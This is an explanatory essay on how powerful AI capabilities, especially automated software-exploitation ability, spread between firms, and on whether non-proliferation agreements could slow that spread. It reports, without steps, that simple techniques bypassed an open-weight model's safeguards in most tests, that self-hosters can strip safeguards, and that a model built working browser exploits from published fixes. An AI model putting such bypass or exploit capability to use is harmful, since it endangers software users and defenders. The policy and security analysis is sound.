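# The spread of powerful AI and non-proliferation agreements among technology firms

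## What is AI proliferation, and what would a non-proliferation agreement between firms be?

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability from the firms that first built it to many other actors. The clearest recent case is the ability to break into software. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a group of trusted security teams, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and warned that other developers would have similar models before long. In August the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) launched GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic and found that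 it too can build complete attacks on software by itself.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored nearly the same on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account alone might not be strong evidence. But a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also judged GLM-5.3 the strongest downloadable model for such work so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

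OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview before Z.ai did. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two runs out of ten, compared with three out of ten for Mythos Preview. The capability had spread to a second company, but that company kept its model on its own servers, so the two firms could still decide who used the capability. They lost that control when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A non-proliferation agreement is a mutual promise by firms to keep specified models, capabilities or uses from specified recipients, and it has to take effect before a model with the capability is published.

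### Models, weights and access

A model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further, which changes what it will and won't do.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep the weights of their best models private. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on servers the company controls. Under restricted access, the developer does the same but serves only users it has vetted. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can monitor for misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, ban users and withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these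 options as permanently lost once the weights are released.

Safeguards trained into the model are included in the download, but CAISI noted in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well these resist clever prompting. Z.ai still delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive functions. Critics quoted in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* doubted that such limits would work once people can alter the model or combine it with other tools.

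A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as building attacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has reached that level but still trails the frontier. In tests by the security firm Irregular, reported by The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. So China can be months behind the frontier even if the Mythos capability is public.

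An agreement could restrict a fixed level of capability or whatever is most advanced at the time. A fixed capability gets cheaper to reproduce. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Training it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule that restricts a fixed capability therefore has to cover more and smaller actors every year, someday perhaps including individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. A rule that restricts the most advanced capabilities applies to only a handful of developers, but it stops covering each capability once the frontier moves past it.

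Proliferation is not bad by definition. AISI lists benefits of open weights: organisations can run a model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold but doubts that releasing Mythos itself in April would have been a disaster. However, a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October left him nervous about saying so.

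### What spreads, and who can still step in

AI spreads most plainly when the model itself does, through publication, a leak or theft. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and within a week somebody had leaked it online. Until the model's weights leave the developer's control, the developer can intervene at every request to the model. Afterwards, websites can delete the copies they host and cloud companies can refuse to run them, but neither step affects a copy on a private machine. The remaining options are to catch people who misuse the model or to fix weaknesses in whatever they might attack.

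Know-how can spread without anyone copying a model's weights. Z.ai did not need Anthropic's weights to build GLM-5.3. By its own account, it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further in longer and more varied task environments. Some know-how concerns the software around a model. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep says in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in his firm's tests came from this software, which picks out the relevant code and directs the model to likely weak points. Employers can keep such methods secret for a time, and governments can restrict the chips without which the methods are of little use. But a firm that secures its own weights does not stop a competitor from working out the same methods. Dennison also said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks, but he was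 speaking after GLM-5.2 came out in June, and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

Finished applications also spread capabilities. An app that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image can be used by someone who knows nothing about model weights. Bernardi and colleagues name fake intimate imagery among the harms that open-weight models have already caused. More people can intervene here than in the other cases: app stores can remove the app, payment companies can stop processing its payments, hosts and advertising networks can stop serving it, and the police can pursue its makers. But the underlying model remains available, so somebody else can build another app on it. A promise to keep such apps out of a store may be well worth having, but it covers only one use and shouldn't count as evidence that firms can contain a capability.

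### The parts of an agreement

Suppose that in April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed a one-page agreement. For nine months, none of them would publish the weights of a model that could build attacks as well as Mythos Preview, or sell access to such a model to anyone they had not vetted. This hypothetical agreement has all the parts a real one would need, most of which are hard to write.

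The first choice in designing an agreement is who signs it. Those three signatories would have included both firms known to have the capability that month, but not Z.ai, so the agreement would have done nothing directly to stop the release of GLM-5.3. Besides developers, the signatories could include the cloud companies that rent out computing power or the websites that host downloads.

The signatories then have to specify what they are withholding, which could be model weights, access to models through servers, research methods, or one function of a model that is otherwise on sale. To restrict a capability, they also need a test for it and a threshold score. On the ExploitBench counts above, a threshold of 10% of attempts would cover both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, while a threshold of 15% would cover neither.

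Whom firms deny access to is partly a question of fairness, because vetting admits some defenders and excludes others. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to this problem. According to CNA, it argued that small security teams and open-source software developers should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than depend on a few closed providers. A narrower promise might exclude only customers who are anonymous or fail an identity check.

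The term could be a fixed number of months, or it could last until some condition is met, such as software makers having repaired the worst flaws. The researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and firms would make a promise of this sort to lengthen or protect it. That buffer may be short. In tests before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI found that open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On those figures, the nine-month promise would still have bound its signatories after outsiders had published equivalent models.

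Somebody has to check that signatories comply with the agreement. Anyone can see when a signatory publishes a model's weights, but if it quietly sells access to a customer outside the agreed group, only the firm and the customer know. To establish whether an unreleased model passes the threshold, an outsider needs access to it before release. A firm would be reluctant to give that access to a commercial rival, and somewhat less reluctant to give it to a public body such as AISI or CAISI.

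Finally, the parties need to decide what happens after a breach. They might publicise it, expel the offender, free the others from their promises, or claim damages if the agreement is a contract. If the breach lets a model's weights spread, no penalty can get them back, so a sanction is useful only if it deters the firm.

### Three arrangements that look similar

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to a harm into stages. The first two are development, when someone builds a capability, and diffusion, when it becomes available to others. A non-proliferation agreement limits diffusion, so its signatories may build whatever they like but must restrict who gets it. A pacing agreement instead commits its parties to slow the development of stronger models. A firm could keep a non-proliferation agreement but break a pacing agreement by racing ahead in secret and releasing nothing,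 or do the reverse by training no new models and publishing the weights of every one it has.

Governments impose export controls, which bind firms whether or not they agree. SC Media reported that the United States imposed one on the latest versions of Mythos and soon lifted it. A government can punish violations, which a group of companies mostly can't, and it can change or lift the controls without consulting them.

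A firm can hold back without an agreement, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and Z.ai did with its two-week delay. For a while, this may have the same effect on outsiders as an agreement would. But the firm has no assurance that its competitors will also hold back, and it has no obligation to them to continue.

### The nuclear treaty behind the term

The word "non-proliferation" comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty is essentially a bargain between states that had nuclear weapons and states that did not. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to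 civilian nuclear technology and are promised cooperation in developing it, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the second group. Each state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare its records with what they count and measure on site. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The inspectors aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency takes to be about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In the early 1990s, inspectors uncovered a secret programme in Iraq that routine checks of declared sites had missed. The agency later drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The agency reports violations to the UN Security Council.

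The treaty also bars members from selling nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without the bomb unless the material involved comes under inspection. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. The system has gaps, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

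*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. To keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, it proposes that states track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and give AI companies reasons to detect and block malicious users. The plan is meant for governments, but firms that agreed among themselves could protect weights and block malicious users far more easily than they could track chips.

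How far AI proliferation resembles nuclear proliferation is disputed, but one clear difference is that model weights are easy to copy. A country has to produce bomb material in large, conspicuous plants, and it has less if it gives some away. A firm that hands over its weights still has them, and the recipient can pass them on to many others, so an inspector has no fixed stock to check against records. The hardware to run the copies costs money, but not much for a single use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

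The other difference is that the parties are companies. A state that joins the nuclear treaty has police and customs officers to enforce its promise on everyone in its territory, but a company can bind only itself, its staff can leave for a competitor, and its government can overrule it. States without nuclear weapons also got something in return for signing the treaty, whereas an agreement among leading AI developers would include only companies that already have the capability. In that respect it would be closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to the treaty. The people it shut out, including the small security teams on whose behalf Z.ai complained, would get nothing in return unless the signatories chose to offer it.

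## How do powerful AI capabilities spread beyond the firms that first build them?

An AI capability can spread beyond the firm that first built it in six ways. Another firm can develop it independently, usually for less money than the first one spent. The developer can publish the model's weights, which lets anyone download it. A competitor can train its own model on the first model's answers (distillation). Thieves can steal the weights. Researchers can learn the methods from a paper or take their knowledge of them to a new employer. Finally, the developer can sell customers access to the model. For a non-proliferation agreement, whether the spread can be reversed matters more than how fast it happens. A developer can quickly close a customer's account, but it can't remove a competitor's knowledge of how to train a model.

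### Independent development at falling cost

A firm can develop a capability independently, with nothing from the firm that had it first except perhaps the knowledge that it is possible. It needs chips, data, engineers and money, though the money needed falls every year. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

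Two trends brought the cost down. AI chips delivered twice as much computation per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for that accuracy about every nine months. Over four years, the first trend divides the cost by four and the second by about 40. Together they divide it by about 160, which would turn $1,000 into roughly $6 and explains nearly all of the fall.

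Pilz and colleagues express this as a formula. A developer who invests i dollars in computing gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, which produces what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that the investment i needed for a fixed performance p falls, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year.

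"Performance" in the formula is directly measurable, for example by how well a model predicts the next word of an unfamiliar text. Capabilities, such as solving programming problems, can appear abruptly as performance rises. The cost curve is therefore fairly reliable for predicting when a second firm will be able to match the first firm's model, but less so for predicting what new abilities either firm will have by then.

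Running a model also gets cheaper. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser, found in July 2026 that a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $0.40 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), down from about $20 three years earlier. Mozilla credits much of the fall to open-weight models, which forced the rest of the market to cut prices.

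The richest developers catch up with one another quickly through independent development. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A model can take the lead by being slightly better on average, so this doesn't mean that rivals reproduce every new ability in seven weeks. However, a leading firm that assumes its rivals are far behind will usually be wrong.

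Nobody can reverse this kind of spread. A government can cut off a newcomer's chip supply, but the newcomer keeps the models it has already trained and the staff who know how to train more.

### Why the best model costs more while old abilities get cheaper

The best models have become more expensive to train even as efficiency has improved quickly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. Developers have put the savings from better chips and algorithms, along with a lot of new money, into larger models, because a model that beats the competition is worth far more to them than a cheaper version of last year's model.

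Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the same point about Mythos, arguing that its abilities may become very cheap but its successor will cost more than it did. A buyer who needs only a certain level of ability can wait for the price to fall, but waiting doesn't help a buyer who has to keep up with the best-equipped attacker or business rival.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that once needed a world-class cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. She argues that a rule restricting a fixed capability would therefore eventually have to deal with somebody who has eight chips in a basement. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the enrichment it required, kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with a few big plants and end up watching everyone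 with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Pilz and colleagues argue that at first only a developer with a very large budget can train a model with some new ability, which they call Capability X. As efficiency improves, medium-sized companies can do so too, and later individuals can. But the large developer benefits from the same improvements, so by the time an individual has Capability X, the large developer has a considerably better model.

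In practice, the leader has a bigger advantage than in the simple version of the model, which wrongly assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone gets new techniques at the same time. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others, they attract many of the researchers who discover better algorithms, and some, such as Google and Amazon, design their own chips.

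Smaller developers can catch up with the leader on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, which left the leader little room to improve. Some dangerous abilities also do not need a huge budget. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models, but they allow that specialised biological tools may be an exception. A group of large AI companies might not know who had built such a tool.

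For general-purpose models, there is usually a period in which only a few firms have a new capability. Those firms could sign an agreement covering everyone who has it. The period ends whether or not they sign, because falling costs allow firms outside the original group to develop the capability too.

All of this assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. The other routes let people use models that others have trained, and most of these routes are much faster.

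### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, recipients get the finished model on the day of release without paying for any of its training. They also get any capabilities that nobody has noticed yet. The developer can't recall the weights afterward, even if it chooses not to publish its next model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot easily withdraw them later. In October 2022 the New York company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. In August 2024 Runway deleted the model from its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, without a public explanation. Software that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until somebody changed the address. But people had already downloaded the model millions of times and built many variants of it, and other users soon put copies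 back on Hugging Face. The model was a few gigabytes and ran on an ordinary gaming computer, so many people could run their own copies without a website.

The newest open-weight models are as easy to copy as earlier ones but much harder to run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it uses 64 or more AI chips, so most people who have a copy can't run it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

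The hardware needed to run Kimi K3 slows its spread to individuals, but does little to slow its spread to companies or governments, which can buy or rent that hardware. A cloud company can also run Kimi K3 and sell access to it, so customers need no hardware of their own. The cloud company could monitor its customers, but Moonshot has no way to make it do so. The hardware barrier is also temporary, because the cost of running a model with a given level of ability keeps falling.

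Recipients of open models can now use them for economically valuable work as well as experiments. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did such work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming and office tasks on which Anthropic built a business with more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

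Recipients also get a model whose safeguards may fail. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison. Misuse can also be cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 and about $1,000 of computing to build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

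### Distillation

A company that wants its model to write code as well as a competitor's can send the competitor's model a few million programming problems, keep the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The competitor has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. The company gains much of the competitor's ability on the kinds of problems it sent, but it doesn't get the model's weights and may not gain ability on other kinds of problems.

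In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University gave an early demonstration of how cheaply one model can be trained on another's answers. They bought 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train the smallest of Meta's Llama models for under $100 in computing. The result, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in the researchers' own small comparison. Later that year Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested such imitations more thoroughly and found that they had picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. A small model trained on a limited number of answers therefore falls short of the large model it imitates. A company that already has a strong model and collects millions of answers is in a better position, because it is mostly improving skills that its model partly has.

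In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are a competitor's accusations, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models. Moonshot's engineers, for example, could have built a very good model without Claude's answers. Still, MiniMax's reported speed suggests that distillation can begin within a day of a model's release.

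A developer can ban the accounts it catches copying its model, but the copier keeps the answers it collected and the model it trained on them. Developers can also try to make distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse. *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, concludes that such technical measures are unlikely to be enough alone, because they don't remove the incentive to copy. A strong model is valuable, and copying one is still cheaper than building one from scratch.

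Restricting access is a stronger defence against distillation, since a company can't train on answers it can't get. But if Anthropic sells a model only to vetted customers and another firm sells a comparable one to everybody, a copier can use the other firm's model. A promise to restrict access therefore works better when every firm with the capability makes it.

### Theft, published research and staff moves

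Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads openly released weights, in the time it takes to transfer the files. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Weights can also leak through a customer, without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model, which then circulated online.

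Developers can't retrieve stolen weights, but theft doesn't always lead to wide proliferation. A government that steals a valuable model has good reason to keep it to itself, as the developer did, and if it does, only the two of them have the capability. A thief who posts the weights online makes them as available as if the developer had published them. Firms that agree not to publish weights would therefore also want an agreement to secure them, because a leak from the least secure signatory would make the others' restraint pointless.

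Published research spreads the methods for building a model, but not the model itself. Anyone can read a paper as soon as it appears, and publication can't be reversed, but using the methods still takes chips and money. The leading companies have mostly stopped publishing such papers. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of that for GPT-4 in 2023, partly for commercial reasons and partly because of the risk of misuse. Firms have therefore been limiting this route for years without needing an agreement.

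Now that developers publish less, new techniques spread mainly when employees change companies, according to Pilz and colleagues. A new hire knows things a paper would leave out, such as which experiments failed, which settings work at a large scale, and which promising ideas took months and didn't work. One person's knowledge takes a while to change what a company can build, but the old employer will find it very hard to stop that knowledge from spreading. California, where many of the leading developers have offices, won't enforce most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor.

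Trade secret law protects firms' documents. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was involved with Chinese technology firms. The conviction punished Ding and may deter others, but a court can't confirm that nobody has learned from the files.

Firms could agree not to hire each other's researchers. This would slow the spread of capabilities through hiring, but it would harm the researchers. Competition authorities tend to treat such agreements harshly.

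### Paid access

A customer who pays for access can use a capability the day it goes on sale, without hardware or expertise. This is the fastest route for most people and the easiest to reverse, because the developer can cut off the customer's access. But the developer can't take back what the customer has already made, whether a working attack or a collection of answers for distillation. Some developers also let customers partly retrain a model on the developer's servers, which gives customers more freedom while keeping the weights on those servers.

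Serving costs and chip shortages also limit paid access. Leicht points out that each additional customer of a frontier model costs the developer a lot to serve. A developer that is short of chips can't sell to everyone anyway, so promising to sell only to vetted customers may lose it little revenue. The promise will lose it more once it has spare chips.

Customers may have other ways to get powerful AI. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) describes a formal model in which users choose between channels that society can monitor and channels that it can't, based on the cost of each. A policy that changes the relative costs can move users into the monitored channels, move them out of those channels, or have no effect.

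Suppose a small security firm pays $2,000 a month for a monitored model and could run an open-weight model for $3,000. If vetting adds $1,500 a month in paperwork and delay, the firm saves money by switching, and nobody monitors it any more. If a policy instead raises the price of renting chips without an identity check, the firm has even more reason to stay with the monitored model. If the firm can't do its work without the best model, neither measure affects its choice.

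A non-proliferation agreement between the leading developers would mostly make their own monitored services harder to use. The number of customers who would leave depends on how good the unmonitored alternatives are, and that depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models use the same basic method. Researchers take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between them. The estimates range from about two to seven months, partly because researchers use different tests and count from different dates.

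*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general score designed to compare models released years apart. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out in those 29 days, so an estimate made on release day measures the gap at its smallest.

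Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which Tom's Hardware describes as in line with Epoch AI's general estimate of four. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about a year.

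There are reasons to doubt that open-weight models will catch up with closed models and stay level. Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing of the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Mozilla's own average of leading tests put closed models ahead by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025, and by 3.3 points in July 2026. The gap narrowed when open-weight developers caught up with one generation of models and widened when closed developers produced the next. Mozilla advocates open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

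Cybersecurity matters most for the cases in this debate, and several groups have measured it separately. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test behind AISI's range of four to seven months. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from non-specialist to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February 2026 on these tasks, a lag of four months. The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from November 2025 on this test, a lag of seven months.

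AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because general training on longer tasks could improve how well a model follows a long plan without any new training in hacking, and Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 on longer tasks.

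The safety research firm Lyptus Research found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 5.7 months, a figure between AISI's two, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus ran 291 hacking tasks, and ten security professionals helped establish how long each would take a person. The length of task that the best models could handle was also doubling about every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could manage tasks roughly half as long. With five times as many tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from tasks of about three hours to tasks of more than ten. A test with a small token budget can therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with a model that is already public.

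Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models seem to conflict. CAISI put it about four months behind, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. The two organisations use different tests, but some of the disagreement may come from measuring on different dates. Epoch AI's newsletter for 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes the best open-weight model of that day as level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Those closed models would date from late March or April, around the time of the Mythos announcement, which came four months before the release of GLM-5.3. The two estimates may well describe the same gap, with CAISI measuring it near the release and Epoch AI two months later.

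No single benchmark can reliably measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. On an old, easy test, nearly every recent model scores close to full marks, so the gap no longer shows. On a new, very hard one, most models fail, and the few that succeed look further ahead than they are. Estimates of the lag also count from a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that labs may have had equally good models for some time before then. If a firm keeps a new capability private for three months and an open-weight model matches it two months after release, defenders outside the firm have had two months to use the capability, although it has existed for five.

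In Raschka's comparison by country, the best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the lag would have been about six months instead of three, which would have given people substantially more time to repair software. An agreement without the Chinese developers would therefore not cover the open-weight models that follow the frontier most closely.

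### How demand outgrows control

A lag measures only how long the first outsiders take to get a capability, not how many others will want it afterwards or how hard it would be to keep it from them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models this problem. In the model, each actor tries to acquire a capability if it is worth more to them than it would cost, so more actors try as the cost falls. A regime that wants to control the capability will tolerate a certain number of holders. The gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the regime tolerates determines how much enforcement it has to do. That work may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

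To illustrate how quickly a capability can spread, suppose one costs $81 million to build when it first appears, and the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. (This is close to the ImageNet trend, which was slightly faster.) Suppose also that everyone who can afford the capability wants it, and that the regime will tolerate ten holders.

| Years since the capability appeared | Cost of acquiring it | Actors who can pay | Actors to keep out |
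|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $81 million | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | $9 million | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | $1 million | 400 | 390 |

At first, only four actors can afford the capability, and the regime would accept ten, so it doesn't have to exclude anyone. Under the same rules, it has to exclude 30 actors after two years and 390 after four.

Suppose that export controls or limits on renting chips triple the cost. The capability then costs $3 million in year four instead of $1 million, and it reaches $1 million in year five, a delay of one year. A control that made the capability nine times as expensive would delay it by two years. Each further year of delay requires tripling the cost again, which gets harder, while the underlying cost keeps falling. In Sytsma's terms, such tools affect the actors near the margin. In year two, raising the cost from $9 million to $27 million stops actors who could pay the first amount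 but not the second. It doesn't affect the four richest actors, who can still pay, or someone with $50,000, who couldn't afford the capability anyway.

In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, so falling costs alone aren't enough to end it. Policy can influence two of the conditions. Besides raising the cost of acquisition, a regime can look for ways to enforce its rules that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. Suppose the regime in the example has $10 million a year to spend. If watching each excluded actor costs $100,000 a year, the regime spends $3 million in year two and would need $39 million in year four, so it fails between those years. If it builds an automatic system that costs $5 million a year plus $10,000 per actor, it needs only $8.9 million in year four and can continue for a while.

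The example covers only independent development. If one of the first four holders publishes the weights, others no longer need $81 million. They need only enough computing to run the model, which might cost tens or thousands of dollars for a single task. All 400 actors can then have the capability in the first year, along with many who could never have raised $1 million. An agreement among the four could prevent this, because they decide whether to publish, but it cannot stop the cost of independent development from falling. At most, it can keep outsiders on that slower route, which has recently taken some firms only a few months, according to the measurements above.

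Sytsma similarly concludes that governments should use the time that controls provide to build downstream safeguards and defences. He recommends concentrating on the other things an attacker needs to cause harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become widely available. For a biological weapon, that could mean laboratory materials and made-to-order DNA, which suppliers can refuse to sell. Comparable requirements are harder to identify for a cyberattack, where the attacker may need little more than the model, a computer and a target with unpatched software.

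## Does limiting access to powerful AI do more good than harm?

Limiting access to an AI model keeps it from attackers, but also from many more people who would use it well. Supporters and critics of these limits mostly agree that AI will make some attacks easier. They disagree about how much damage a few attackers could do, how long anyone can keep a capability from them, and whether everyone else can prepare in that time.

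### The case for limits

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this attack and argue that an AI model could give a similar group the expertise it lacks, with step-by-step guidance on designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it. Unlike sarin, a pathogen reproduces, so a small release could become a pandemic. By early 2025, some models without biological safeguards scored above expert level on several virology tests.

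The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder if a model could guide them through it. Among 10,000 vetted users, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, even if the vetting catches none of them. Among 50 million people who can run a downloaded model, it is 50. Most of them would probably fail, but nobody would want to rely on all 50 failing. If each could only commit a small fraud, the police could deal with them, and the benefits to everyone else might well outweigh the harm.

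Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict a technology that helps attackers more than defenders and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure meets both conditions. If a technology favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider restriction debatable. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if criminals could use it.

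Attackers have the advantage with pathogens because a disease can spread much faster than anyone can develop a cure, and with infrastructure because repairs are slow. Google updates Chrome so often that a flaw doesn't stay useful to attackers for long. But a water company may be running software whose maker has gone out of business, or a system it can't shut down for repairs, so a flaw can stay open for years. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw, so the defender has to fix them all. On this view, a model that can break into browsers is less worrying than one that can break into water plants.

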